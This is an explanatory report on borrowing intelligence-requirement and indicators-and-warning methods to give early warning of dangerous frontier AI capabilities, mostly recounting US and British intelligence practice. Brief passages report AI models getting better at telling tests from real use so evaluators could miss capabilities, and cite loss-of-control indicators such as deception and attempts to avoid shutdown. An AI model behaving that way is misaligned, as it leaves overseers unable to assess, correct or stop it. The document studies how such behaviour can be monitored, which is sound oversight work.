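# Intelligence requirements for early warning of dangerous AI capabilities

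## What is an intelligence requirement, and why apply one to AI?

An intelligence requirement is a question that a decision maker needs answered, written down so that the people who gather information know what to look for. Armies and intelligence services have organised their work around such questions for decades. They write the question first, list the events that would help to answer it, and then send out the satellites, agents or patrols. Governments and AI companies similarly want to know early if an AI system has become able to help someone, for example, build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and some people have proposed using the same method. Almost all the experience with it comes from states watching other states, so the case for using it on AI rests largely on analogy.

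### The intelligence cycle

Textbooks usually present intelligence work as a six-step loop called the intelligence cycle. *How the IC Works*, the U.S. Intelligence Community's public guide to its 18 organisations, describes it roughly as follows. In direction, which the guide calls "planning", the president, advisers and departments decide which issues matter, and coordinators turn their concerns into requirements. In collection, the organisations gather raw material, from spies' reports and intercepted signals to newspapers. In processing, specialists decode, translate and sort it. In analysis, analysts weigh the material and write a judgment. In dissemination, officials receive that judgment, and in feedback, they tell the analysts whether it helped.

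Requirements enter at the direction stage, but they can also arise later. An analyst who finds a gap can turn it into a new requirement for the collectors, and an official who reads a finished assessment may ask for more, which starts the loop again. The loop is mainly a teaching diagram. In practice, the steps overlap and people skip some of them. For example, if a photograph already in the archive answers the question, nobody needs to task a satellite.

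### From a question to a decision

In a hypothetical case, a small country's neighbour has begun military exercises near the border, and the head of government must decide whether to call up the reserves. A call-up takes ten days, is expensive and might alarm the neighbour.

An intelligence requirement might be "Will the neighbouring army attack this month?" If a particular decision depends on the answer, the government ranks the question above others. It then becomes a priority intelligence requirement (PIR) and gets first claim on satellites and analysts. How the neighbour's harvest is going can also be a requirement, but one that collectors will get to when they have time.

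Nobody can observe whether an enemy will attack, so the staff break the question into smaller ones that somebody could answer, called essential elements of information. They might ask where the armoured divisions are, whether the artillery has moved forward, and whether ground crews are loading aircraft with bombs.

The next step is to list indicators, the events that would help answer those questions if anyone observed them. Grabo (2002), in *Anticipating Surprise*, a textbook based on some 25 years of warning analysis for the US government, defines an indicator as "a known or theoretical step which the adversary should or may take" in preparing for war, such as setting up field hospitals near the border. An indication is information that the step is happening, such as a dated photograph of the hospital tents. Grabo complained that non-specialists confuse the two terms, and they still do.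 *Priority Intelligence Requirement Management in Divisions and Corps* (Cline, Evans and Harrington, 2025) gives the US Army's current definition of an indicator as information that reflects an adversary's intention or capability, which could cover both. The older distinction is more useful for warning because it separates what people expected to see from what they saw.

Even an indicator is too vague to give to a satellite operator. As Cline and colleagues explain, staff use it to derive a narrower question with a time and a place, such as "Are there hospital tents in the fields east of the railway junction between the 7th and the 10th?" A "no" is also informative, and Grabo counted the absence of something among the possible indications.

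Suppose that by the 10th the tents are up and the artillery has moved, but no crew has loaded a bomb. The analysts judge an attack late in the month more likely than not and tell the head of government, who calls up the reserves. They have given a warning, which is a judgment that a threat is developing, delivered to someone who can act on it in time. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, a study for the US National Intelligence University, found that American agencies have never used the term consistently, though most definitions require that somebody communicate the warning persuasively and in good time. In Grabo's words, warning "does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker". If calling up the reserves takes ten days, the same judgment on the 25th would be close to worthless, so the deadline for the answer depends on the decision it informs. Warning too early can also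 backfire, as Proctor notes, because officials who hear repeated false alarms stop listening.

### Collecting first and asking later

The other approach is to gather whatever comes in and look for meaning afterwards. This is attractive when sensors are cheap, and it avoids having to guess in advance what will matter, but it leaves analysts with more to sort through. Cline and colleagues describe army staffs with so much sensor data that they struggle to tell critical information from irrelevant information. Grabo, writing about an age with far fewer sensors, thought a crisis could easily increase tenfold the number of items an analyst ought to deal with. Before the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, US intelligence had plenty of reliable information about the preparations, but several important items apparently never reached senior officials, partly because there was too much to report.

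That case supports requirements less than it seems to. Grabo thought that errors of judgment probably mattered more than volume, and it is not clear that a written question would have prevented them. The same book stresses how often a report that looked worthless on arrival became important months later, provided an analyst had kept it. Requirements are useful for deciding where to put scarce effort, but a service that used them to decide what to discard would lose such reports.

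### What there is to watch in AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions in biology. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report by a largely Chinese group with international contributors, uses a wider definition that includes specialised models and the agents and robots that developers build on them. It sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, and it treats the frontier as shifting with the tools and permissions people give a model. Analysts who watch frontier AI therefore have to keep reconsidering which systems to watch, which they rarely have to do when tracking a neighbouring country's tank divisions.

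A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could enable severe harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists knowledge relevant to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, along with psychological manipulation, AI research and development, and autonomy. Autonomy raises the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain or correct an AI system. The document also distinguishes capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. Military analysts similarly distinguish what an army could do from what its government intends.

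An evaluation is a structured test of either one. For example, a tester might give a model real software that contains flaws and count how many it finds. In one competition mentioned in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large team of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, an AI agent found 77% of the flaws. Evaluations have already changed decisions. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In intelligence terms, an evaluation is one means of collection, alongside company reports, public records and secret sources. However, results before release do not reliably predict how a model will perform in real use, a problem the report calls the "evaluation gap". Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous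 capability.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or government has said it will act. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), names "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. It also includes "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. If, hypothetically, the danger began at a score of 80% and models could gain up to 15 points between rounds, the alert threshold would have to be 65%. Such a scheme comes close to a priority requirement because it includes a question, a sign to look for and a promise to act.

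### The case for borrowing the practice, and the main worry

Few people can test a frontier model well. The World Internet Conference compared 24 countries, using public information up to the end of August 2026, and found most relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Because the comparison used only public information, a government with a good secret programme would score worse than it deserves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study drafted mainly by language models under human direction, recommends that governments and charities pay for more testing outside the companies. The number of possible tests keeps growing, since every capability on the Singapore list could need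 checking in every new model with every set of tools. Nobody can run them all, so somebody is already choosing which to run, and a written requirement at least lets others see and challenge that choice.

Sarma and colleagues argue that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and they want decision makers to name in advance the observations that would make them revise their plans. Their examples include AI that completes multiweek software projects on its own and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Naming such triggers early would ease what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma", in which officials may entrench rules that do not work if they act too soon, or leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive data. An intelligence requirement cannot make the evidence arrive sooner, but it can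 get officials to decide how much evidence is enough before they know who would be embarrassed by the findings.

Part of the method has already been applied to AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators for loss of control, including deception and attempts to avoid shutdown, and keeps Grabo's distinction between indicators and indications. The institute says all seven have already appeared in experiments, research or deployed products, so its scale grades the danger by where and how often they appear, from level 0 (nothing observed) to level 5 (control has fundamentally broken down). The proposal starts with these signs and leaves concrete countermeasures to later publications, whereas an intelligence requirement would start with a decision, such as who has to do what at level 3.

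The comparison with armies is imperfect. An invasion requires fuel, trucks and orders, and the government planning it knows about it. New AI capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and even the developers may learn of them only after release. In one respect AI is easier to monitor, because a tester with access can run experiments on the model, while an analyst can't order a foreign army to mobilise to see how long it takes.

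This unpredictability also raises the main worry about requirements, that people who work from a list of questions may stop noticing what is not on it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that unexpected capabilities are often discovered only once a system is in use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly criticizes Google DeepMind for monitoring capabilities but no other signs of risk. Sarma and colleagues want monitoring that can detect sudden breaks as well as extend existing trends, but it is hard to write a question about a break that nobody has imagined. People without a list also miss things, so the worry is justified only if a list makes them miss more.

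### Three ways to fail

When judging intelligence requirements, it helps to separate three failures: nobody asked the question, somebody asked it but nobody collected the answer, or collectors got the answer but the people who mattered did not believe it or act on it. After a surprise, investigators tend to ask whether there was a warning, a division into success and failure that Ikani (2025) challenges in *Beyond the Binary*.

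In the border example, a government that thinks only about its land frontier and suffers an attack from the sea has failed to ask. If it asks about the artillery while its only satellite is pointed elsewhere, it has failed to collect. If its leader reads the analysts' note on the 10th and decides that the neighbour is bluffing, it has failed to heed the answer. The same three failures could happen with AI. Nobody thinks to test for some new form of manipulation. A ministry asks about biological weapons but has no testers with access to the newest model. A company releases a model unchanged on Monday after it crossed the company's alert threshold on Friday.

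One failure can lead to another. Grabo's list of recurring errors includes poor perception of emerging threats, particularly unlikely but very dangerous ones, and the thin collection that results. But even good collection does not guarantee a response. On 3 October 1950 Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador that China would enter the Korean War if US and UN forces crossed the 38th parallel. Chinese troops appeared in Korea around 26 October. On 15 November an American interagency committee issued a judgment that Grabo considered a substantial warning, though it could have been stronger. No one ordered a halt to the advance towards the Chinese border, and the main Chinese offensive began on 26 November. Grabo conceded that no one can say who read the committee's judgment or how many believed it. Outsiders often cannot tell disbelief from inaction, which is a good reason to count them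 as one failure.

A written requirement most directly affects collection, because its purpose is to direct collectors. It may also make an answer harder to ignore if the official who has to act on it helped write the question. It offers no protection against questions that nobody asked, and it could do harm if a full list of requirements leads everyone to assume that nothing is missing.

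## How do governments turn stated priorities into collection?

A military commander can quickly turn a question into a collection task because the staff who need the answer and the units that can find it both report to the commander. National governments rarely have this advantage because several departments run the satellites, listening stations and agents, and each has its own questions. Since the 1970s, the United States has made three main attempts to rank these questions across departments. How closely collectors followed the rankings has depended heavily on who controlled their budgets.

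### Inside a military headquarters

Suppose a brigade commander is defending a river that the enemy could cross at two places, one in the north and one in the south. The commander has one battalion in reserve and must eventually send it to one of them, and the wrong choice could lose the battle.

The U.S. Army's *Plan Requirements and Assess Collection* (2014) describes how a staff would turn that decision into orders for scouts and drones. The staff first study the terrain and the enemy and list what they do not know. They then test the plan against the enemy's likely moves in a wargame to find the points at which the commander will have to choose. The commander then names the "critical information requirements", the few facts that those choices depend on. Some concern the commander's own side, such as whether the reserve has enough fuel. The others are PIRs, which cover the enemy, the terrain,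 the weather and civilians. Here the PIR would be "At which crossing will the enemy's main force attack?" Commanders keep the list short because they have only a few drones and patrols to cover every question on it.

The next step depends on which manual the staff use. Headquarters that combine several services follow joint doctrine, whose core publication is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Intelligence* (2013). They still break a requirement into essential elements of information, such as "Where is the enemy's bridging equipment?" The Army dropped that term in 2014. Its staffs go straight from the PIR to indicators, and from each indicator to "specific information requirements". The two methods differ mostly in their labels. Under either manual, staffs end up asking questions as specific as whether trucks carrying bridge sections turn north at a particular road fork between midnight and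 dawn.

The intelligence officer then works out which units could watch the fork and recommends one, and the operations officer gives the order. If the unit cannot do the job, it reports back. In the Army's example, a team is ordered to intercept enemy communications but lacks equipment that can receive the signal. The staff must then change the task or ask a neighbouring or higher headquarters for help.

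Every critical requirement also needs a deadline, which the Army calls the "latest time information is of value". Suppose the bridging trucks take six hours from the fork to the river and the reserve takes four hours to reach the northern crossing. The commander then has two hours to send the reserve after the trucks turn north. If the staff take half an hour to interpret the drone's pictures and pass on the result, the drone crew must spot the turn within ninety minutes. After that the question is no longer critical, and the drone can do something else. The staff can also tie the deadline to an event, such as the first enemy vehicle reaching the river.

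During the operation, the staff remove questions they have answered and add new ones. A Joint Staff paper on good practice in joint headquarters advises using priority intelligence requirements to direct analysts' time and the flow of reports, as well as the collectors. The chain works well for choosing between two crossings, but the Army restricts critical requirements to "predictable events or activities" and to one commander's decisions in one operation.

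### Colby's Key Intelligence Questions

In the early 1970s the Director of Central Intelligence ran the CIA and was also responsible for coordinating every other American intelligence agency, but the Secretary of Defense controlled most of the intelligence budget. The Church Committee, a U.S. Senate investigation of the agencies, found in 1976 that the director could give collectors outside the CIA only general guidance. To change a defence intelligence budget, the director had to persuade the Secretary of Defense or appeal to the President. Directors had appealed only twice in five years, and won both times.

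William Colby, who became Director of Central Intelligence in 1973, tried to gain more influence with a short list of questions. The CIA's *Key Intelligence Questions for FY 1974* (1974), a set of memos that introduced the scheme to the agencies, set two main criteria. Each question had to identify a problem of major current importance to policymakers and provide a basis for measuring the agencies' performance. Colby had told the President that an evaluation would follow and that its results would influence future decisions about resources.

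The agencies' comments on the draft helped add nuclear proliferation and the law of the sea to the list. They proposed so many other changes that Colby could not accept them all without changing the list's character. Colby also preferred questions about subjects that already received considerable agency resources, or were likely to. That made performance easier to measure, but it must have counted against subjects that nobody was watching yet. As a partial remedy, Colby gave all the agencies' suggestions, including the rejected ones, to the National Intelligence Officers, the director's senior specialists, to use in their own programmes.

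For fiscal year 1975 there were 69 questions, about a third of them on Soviet foreign policy and military technology. The National Intelligence Officers met with the agencies to work out what was already known about each question and who would collect the rest. The agencies made commitments, and at the end of the year the director judged how well they had done.

The U.S. Senate committee reviewed the first full year and had difficulty identifying many activities that had changed. The strategy reports came out nine months after the questions and mostly listed work already under way. The list also failed to set priorities, because nearly every topic fit under one of its questions. Colby's older directive on priorities remained in force, and the Defense Department wrote more than 1,000 key questions of its own.

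The agencies differed widely in how far they cooperated. Only 7% of reports from the Defense Intelligence Agency's attachés, the military officers posted to embassies, responded to Colby's questions. Those 2,111 reports covered 34 of the 69 questions. The agency argued, fairly, that attachés can get only certain kinds of information, but it also wrote its collection requests first and matched them to the questions "somewhat as an afterthought". The CIA's clandestine service, which Colby commanded, would not divert effort to a question unless it fitted the service's existing objectives. Its managers pointed out that recruiting an agent takes too long to close an intelligence gap in the near term.

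The committee thought that only the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had made a serious effort. About 70% of the NSA's requirements and roughly half of its operations and maintenance budget related to the questions. But such percentages are weak evidence that the questions changed anything, because an agency can raise them by relabeling work it would have done anyway.

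The National Intelligence Officers could not tell the two apart in the evaluation, because they had no staff to check the agencies' claims and took the collectors' word for what they had done. The cost figures were no more reliable. The Defense Intelligence Agency assumed that 60% of its attaché budget went on collection and multiplied that amount by the share of reports that answered a question, which gave $1.3 million. The clandestine service estimated hours of work instead. The State Department submitted no collection costs, on the grounds that diplomats' reports were not intelligence collection.

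One year was a short trial, and the committee credited the scheme with letting policymakers state their priorities and bringing the collection managers together. But it concluded that refining the process mattered less than whether a director could steer the agencies at all without more authority over their resources. At best, Colby could shame the worst performers. By analogy, if private companies own the AI models and employ most of the people able to test them, a government that writes questions about those models is closer to Colby's position than to the brigade commander's.

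### Tiers after the Cold War

The next big attempt came in March 1995, when President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 35 (PDD-35), which sorted the most important subjects into tiers. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, intelligence budgets were shrinking, and there was no longer one obvious target.

The directive was secret, but excerpts survive in an internal newsletter, the NSA's *Intelligence Priorities* (1995). Tier 0 was for crises, including any place where American forces were at risk or might soon go. Tier 1A was for hostile or powerful states, then Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba, Russia and China. Tier 1B was for problems that cross borders, such as terrorism, drug trafficking and the spread of nuclear weapons. An interagency group had to meet at least every quarter to recommend what belonged in Tier 0, and it reviewed the other two tiers once a year.

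The Federation of American Scientists' *PDD-35 Intelligence Requirements* pieces together the rest of the directive from published reports. By its account, the tiers ran down to Tier 4, for countries of virtually no interest, and the directive also listed targets on which the agencies would not collect at all. Colby's questions had included no such list. But in May 1995 James Clapper, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a government commission that nobody ever told the agencies what they could stop doing. "Tasking is additive," he complained, according to Johnson's *Intelligence Collection Priorities in an Age of Renewed Superpower Conflict*. Johnson was in the room as an aide. The directive was only two months old, so the complaint may apply more to the years before it.

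Spending followed the tiers to some extent. According to FAS, the 1997 budget request moved funds towards the directive's top priorities, particularly support for military operations and work against weapons proliferation. It is hard to know how much of that shift would have happened without the directive. Johnson estimates that 80 to 85% of American intelligence spending serves military interests, and says the Pentagon's concerns dominate the meetings in which officials assign the tiers. Satellites and other equipment for watching foreign forces are very expensive, which also pushes spending towards military interests. Officials agreed less about priorities lower down the list. Before Covid-19, if someone suggested that epidemics deserved more attention, the others would usually dismiss the idea.

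The tiers also left open how agencies should cover subjects that were not on them. In October 1996 the government amended the scheme to add "global coverage", which meant that agencies should keep some watch on the whole world and be able to shift effort in a crisis. *Rethinking the Concept of Global Coverage in the US Intelligence Community* (Kringen, 2015) found that agencies treated this mainly as a problem of managing scarce resources. Low-ranked subjects got fewer analysts and a narrower range of collection, and coverage of them relied heavily on public sources, embassy reporting and friendly foreign services.

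### The National Intelligence Priorities Framework

The current US system is the National Intelligence Priorities Framework (NIPF), which dates from 2003. The new Director of National Intelligence, whose office (ODNI) oversees the intelligence agencies, took it over in 2005. Its rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 204. The latest version of the directive is ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework* of January 2021. FAS's list of published directives, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still shows that version.

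Cabinet secretaries and the heads of departments that need intelligence propose priorities. So do the heads of the intelligence organisations and the managers responsible for particular regions, subjects and types of collection. Each topic has a senior government expert who settles differences between these proposals and recommends priorities to the director. The President and the National Security Advisor decide the top tier. Only the director can change a priority, whether on instructions from the President or the National Security Advisor, after a routine review, or at short notice when a new problem emerges.

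The main product is a matrix, which under the 2007 rules ranked each topic for each relevant country or group. Missile development, for example, could rank high for one country and low for another. Collectors receive the rank as a code, which officials attach to collection requirements and programmes of analysis. The officials can then count how many reports each priority has produced. A board of collection officials recommends ways to match collection more closely to the ranking, and agencies must take the ranking into account when they plan their budgets.

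ODNI has rewritten the directive twice, and the three versions differ in how firmly they tie ranks to resources.

| | 2007 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the framework | The director's "sole mechanism" for setting priorities | The "primary mechanism" | The President's system for ranking work, managing risk and assessing performance |
| Timetable | President approves topics twice a year; officials update the matrix as often | Published yearly, reviewed quarterly | No fixed interval for reviews |
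| Link to resources | Agencies allocate resources "consistent with" the priorities and their own missions | Priorities inform budgets and allocation | Priorities and evaluations of performance inform budgets and allocation |
| Check on results | Agencies report how well they cover the priorities | Managers and agency heads report yearly what they changed in response | Director reports yearly to the President on agencies' responsiveness |

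ODNI's *Roles and Responsibilities for the National Intelligence Priorities Framework* (2007) used the strongest language about money. The later wording, that priorities should "inform" spending, is a weaker requirement, though it may only describe more accurately what was already happening. ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework* of 2015 arguably had the best check of the three versions. It required managers to identify each year the adjustments they had made because priorities had changed, which is close to what the Church Committee had wanted to know about Colby's questions. The 2021 version has no such rule. Its annual report on responsiveness is broader, but an agency could look responsive without having changed anything.

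FAS's *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* notes that the 2021 version dropped every reference to President Obama's limits on signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals. ODNI told FAS that the limits still applied but did not explain the deletion. The new version also introduced the topic experts and let the director share a version of the matrix with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

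The director has more power to back these ranks than Colby had. The Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2025) lists legal authority to direct how agencies receive National Intelligence Program money and to manage the tasking of collectors. For 2026 the administration requested $81.9 billion for that program and $33.6 billion for a separate military one, so about 71% of the total falls under the director's main budget authority. But the three largest agencies, including the NSA, are part of the Defense Department, and Johnson considers the director the weaker of their two bosses. In August 2025 the director's office also announced plans to cut its staff by more than 40%.

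For many years Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which brings together agency heads and senior officials from the departments that use their reports, drew up an annual list of requirements and priorities for ministers to approve. The list directed the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), which runs agents abroad, and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. The Security Service (MI5) worked mainly from its legal duty to protect national security at home. Since 2010 the National Security Council, which the Prime Minister chairs, has set the overall direction. British forces have a separate chain for military operations, and UK Ministry of Defence doctrine (2023) refers readers to a NATO publication on managing requirements and collection. British officials have less to reconcile than the Americans do because they steer far fewer agencies, but that alone does not prove that collectors follow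 the list more closely.

### Do collectors wait for instructions?

All these systems assume that policymakers state their needs and that collectors then go to work. Arthur Hulnick, a former CIA officer who taught at Boston University, argued in *What's Wrong with the Intelligence Cycle* (2006) that policymakers seldom say what they need. They expect the agencies to know, and to alert them when something important happens. Intelligence managers therefore decide most of what to collect by looking for gaps in the intelligence they already have. Collectors do not wait for guidance either, and they work alongside the analysts instead of handing material to them at a fixed stage.

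The Church Committee's findings support the second half of this claim well, since in 1975 the attachés and the clandestine service kept to their own objectives. The evidence on policymakers is more mixed. When Colby circulated the draft questions, the Treasury collected suggestions from Commerce, Agriculture and other offices, and Colby thought the replies were a useful guide to what senior officials needed. So officials can state their needs if asked directly, at least in a field such as economics where they know what they lack. But their answers may not stay valid for long. Kringen observed that the attention policymakers give an issue at any moment may match neither last month's agenda nor a long-term view of the country's interests.

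Defenders of requirements can accept most of Hulnick's description, because a ranked list helps to divide money and settle disputes even if collectors rarely consult it. The Church Committee described one such dispute, over two Air Force ships that tracked missile tests. When the number of American tests fell in 1970 and 1971, the Air Force wanted to retire both. Partly because the White House was intensely interested in foreign missiles, the Director of Central Intelligence asked for a study of whether intelligence needed the ships. The study concluded that it did, and the director arranged for parts of the Defense Department to share the cost. He could not have ordered the Air Force to keep the ships, but he could bargain by pointing to a need that others recognised.

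Officials also fight over how priorities are ranked, which suggests that they expect the ranks to have consequences. The Washington Times (2010) reported that the White House had moved China from "Priority 1", alongside Iran and North Korea, to "Priority 2". The Director of National Intelligence and the head of the CIA had opposed the change, and senior intelligence leaders feared that it would hamper collection on China's military and its cyberattacks. They may have been defending their agencies' standing as much as the country's knowledge of China, but they probably would not have argued over a rank that had no effect.

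On this evidence, requirements are more useful for budgets and bargaining than for steering collectors from day to day. That use has value, but it is easy to abuse. In 1975, both the Defense Intelligence Agency and the clandestine service cited Colby's questions to justify their budgets but showed little sign of changing their programmes to answer them.

### Evidence of better results

There is little evidence that any of these systems improved intelligence. Most of it concerns whether agencies worked on the listed subjects, not whether they understood those subjects better or gave earlier warning. No public study seems to have compared the quality of warning before and after a government adopted one of these systems. The U.S. Army manual presents its process as optimal but does not compare units that followed it with units that did not.

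The most useful public assessment of the NIPF is probably Kringen's. He considered a systematic process of this kind clearly necessary when budgets are tight, but found that the agencies' actual allocation of effort "only imperfectly models the NIPF", because each has its own missions and its own department to serve. He doubted that existing practice would systematically improve warning about low-ranked countries, and he thought surprise more likely wherever the agencies had put fewer resources. These are informed judgments rather than measurements, but if they are right, ranking a subject highly should improve warning about that subject and weaken it for others on the list.

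Forecasting scores could provide better evidence. Kringen describes a programme, run by the intelligence agencies' research arm, that held a large forecasting tournament and measured the accuracy of people's probability estimates about world events. An agency could sort scores like these by priority and check whether its forecasts on a subject improved after the subject moved up the list and got worse after it moved down. It would need many forecasts on each subject, and it would have to allow for subjects often moving up because they have become harder to predict. The annual reports that the 2021 directive requires could include this comparison, but the rules require them to cover only how responsive the agencies have been.

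## How do indicators and warnings work?

An agency can learn from a ranked list of priorities which countries and subjects to watch, but not what to look for. Analysts work that out by writing a list of indicators. The method dates from the early Cold War, when American officials feared another Pearl Harbor, and Grabo's textbook is still one of the fullest accounts of it. Analysts imagine how an attack would unfold, list the steps the attacker would have to take, pick out the steps that somebody could observe, and assign collectors to look for them. The analysts record both what the collectors see and what the collectors look for but don't find. If the evidence suggests an attack, the analysts warn the official who has to act.

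### Writing and using a list

Some indicators come from logic. Any army that means to attack must supply its troops, move or at least alert them, and order them forward. Others come from studying the adversary's military doctrine. The most valuable often come from the same country's behaviour in a recent crisis, preferably one that ended in fighting, because if a crisis fades without fighting, nobody can be sure which preparations were real. American analysts refined their lists of Soviet indicators this way after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

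A good indicator list is specific. It may divide "mobilisation", for example, into a dozen separate actions that a collector could spot. But Grabo expected even a major war to involve only a small fraction of the steps on a full list, and collectors to see a smaller fraction still. If a list has 200 items, the adversary might take 50 of those steps and collectors might notice 15. An analyst who waits to tick most of the list will therefore fail to warn before the war starts.

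Timing is harder to judge. American agencies once sorted indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range preparations, but mostly stopped because preparations in real crises did not follow that order. Some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August had moved to the border on 7–8 May, and one regiment reportedly received its ammunition on 9 May and then had to return it. Grabo thought analysts had a good chance of judging whether an adversary was preparing to attack but a poor chance of predicting when. This uncertainty is a problem for a leader who can call up the reserves for two weeks but not for three months.

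Field collectors mostly left the indicator lists in their safes. They almost never received a question about a particular item, and Grabo thought a short list of things to look for in their own city would help them more. The lists mainly helped the analysts who wrote them, because writing them meant working through an adversary's preparations in detail with specialists.

Grabo preferred to record incoming information in a chronology. Analysts enter each odd event under the date it happened, rather than the date they heard of it, and add their own side's moves, which may have provoked it. This can reveal that seemingly unrelated events began in the same week. Keeping a chronology takes a lot of work, which is probably why few analysts did it.

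In Grabo's view, ticking off items had never by itself produced a warning. Someone still has to judge what the adversary intends, and Grabo suggests five questions for doing so. Are the leaders committed to some objective? Could force achieve it? Do they have enough forces, or are they building them up? Have they run out of other options? Is the risk tolerable to them? Five yeses mean an attack is likely, and each no makes it less so. Grabo answered yes to all five for Czechoslovakia in 1968, and to only the first for the Soviet Union's border dispute with China in 1969, which did not lead to a Soviet invasion. However, Grabo gave these answers after the events, when it was much easier to get them right.

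The last step is to tell someone. Grabo thought that professionals usually under-warned for fear of looking alarmist or being wrong, and that some officials had to infer that they had been warned. Vague wording made this worse. One senior CIA estimator found that colleagues who had drafted estimates together attached quite different probabilities to the same words. In one scheme that Grabo reprints, "probable" covers 60% to 90%.

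It is hard to say how well the method works. Grabo believed it had a good record and said that analysts who used it had forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and the Chinese intervention that followed. But the same book says that the United States was not alert to the possibility of the North Korean attack. These statements could both be true if a few analysts saw the attack coming and nobody listened, but then only those analysts earned the good record. Grabo also did not count the method's false alarms. Agencies have not always used the method either, and the 9/11 Commission concluded that they had never really tried such methods against al-Qaeda.

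### How much one sign should change the odds

Numbers avoid the trouble with words like "probable", and they also help analysts decide how much to make of a single sign. The usual tool is Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability from the eighteenth century:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the threat is real before the sign appears, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the sign's diagnostic value, or how many times more likely the sign is if the threat is real than if it is not.

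Suppose analysts think there is a 5% chance that a neighbour will attack in a given month, or odds of 1 to 19. They expect to see field hospitals near the border before 60% of attacks, but also in 10% of months without an attack, because of exercises. The hospitals are therefore 6 times as likely to appear before an attack as in other months, which is a likelihood ratio of 6. If they appear, the odds of an attack rise to 6 to 19, or a 24% chance.

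| What the analysts observe | Likelihood ratio | Odds of attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | none | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One sign | 6 | 6 to 19 | 24% |
| A second, independent sign of equal strength | 6 × 6 = 36 | 36 to 19 | 65% |
| A second report that repeats the first | 6 × 1 = 6 | 6 to 19 | 24% |

A sign that is six times as likely to appear before an attack as in a quiet month still leaves the chance of attack at only about one in four, because quiet months are much more common than months with attacks.

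People can also draw too weak a conclusion when they combine many signs. In *A Theorem for Prediction*, the CIA analyst Zlotnick describes experiments at the University of Michigan in which students read invented intelligence reports and estimated how much more likely each event would be before a war than in peacetime. Multiplying one set of their answers together gave odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, or 95%. When the students judged the whole file by intuition, they typically said 2 to 1, or 67%. This is a good argument for multiplying the estimates, at least when the signs are as clear and separate as they were in the experiment.

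Real signs are seldom independent. Two signs are independent here if, once we know whether an attack is coming, seeing one does not change the chance of seeing the other. A newspaper story based on an agent's report is not independent of that report, so Zlotnick counted several reports of the same event as one piece of evidence. Some overlaps are harder to notice. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick imagines a large country that has been threatening a small one and then sends troops to the border. At the start of the quarrel, the troops would have been a strong sign of invasion. But after weeks of threats and military alerts, the only plausible alternative to invasion is severe pressure, which would also involve moving troops. The likelihood ratio has fallen to about 1, so the troop movement hardly changes the odds of invasion.

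Evidence also becomes less reliable as it ages. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed those assurances should have trusted them a little less each month, because governments change their plans.

The biggest weakness is that the 60% and the 10% are somebody's opinion, because few wars are similar enough to be counted together. If the hospitals actually appear before 40% of attacks and in 20% of other months, the ratio is 2 and the probability rises only to about 10%. Zlotnick therefore advised running the calculation several times with different figures to see whether the conclusion changes. Grabo thought the exact result mattered less than the argument it provoked, since colleagues who arrive at 20% and 70% have to explain to each other why they differ. New AI capabilities have even less history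 to count, so such figures would be mostly guesswork.

### False alarms

In the same example, 100 months contain on average 5 attacks and 95 quiet months. The hospitals appear before 3 of the 5 attacks and in 9.5 of the quiet months. A government that calls up its reserves whenever it sees hospitals will do so 12 or 13 times. About three in four of those call-ups will be false alarms, and the government will still miss two attacks.

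If a government waits for both independent signs, it will have fewer than one false alarm in 100 months, but it will catch only 1.8 of the 5 attacks instead of 3. With the same two signs, it can reduce false alarms only by missing more attacks. To reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, it needs signs with greater diagnostic value, such as full national mobilisation, which Grabo thought practically never happened except before a war.

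Whether 24% is high enough to act on depends on the stakes. If calling up the reserves costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of attack is above 10%, even though most alarms will be false. Grabo similarly argued that a policymaker should care more about the consequences of an attack than about its odds alone. A remote chance of nuclear war deserves more attention than an even chance that someone will build a road.

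This calculation leaves out how false alarms affect the people who hear them. Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, warned against the "worst case" estimate, in which analysts protect themselves by predicting everything an adversary could do. Readers either stop paying attention or become frightened and choose a bad policy. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, for instance, many of the American officials most surprised by it began to worry about an invasion of Romania, although Grabo reports almost no sign of Soviet troops gathering on the Romanian border.

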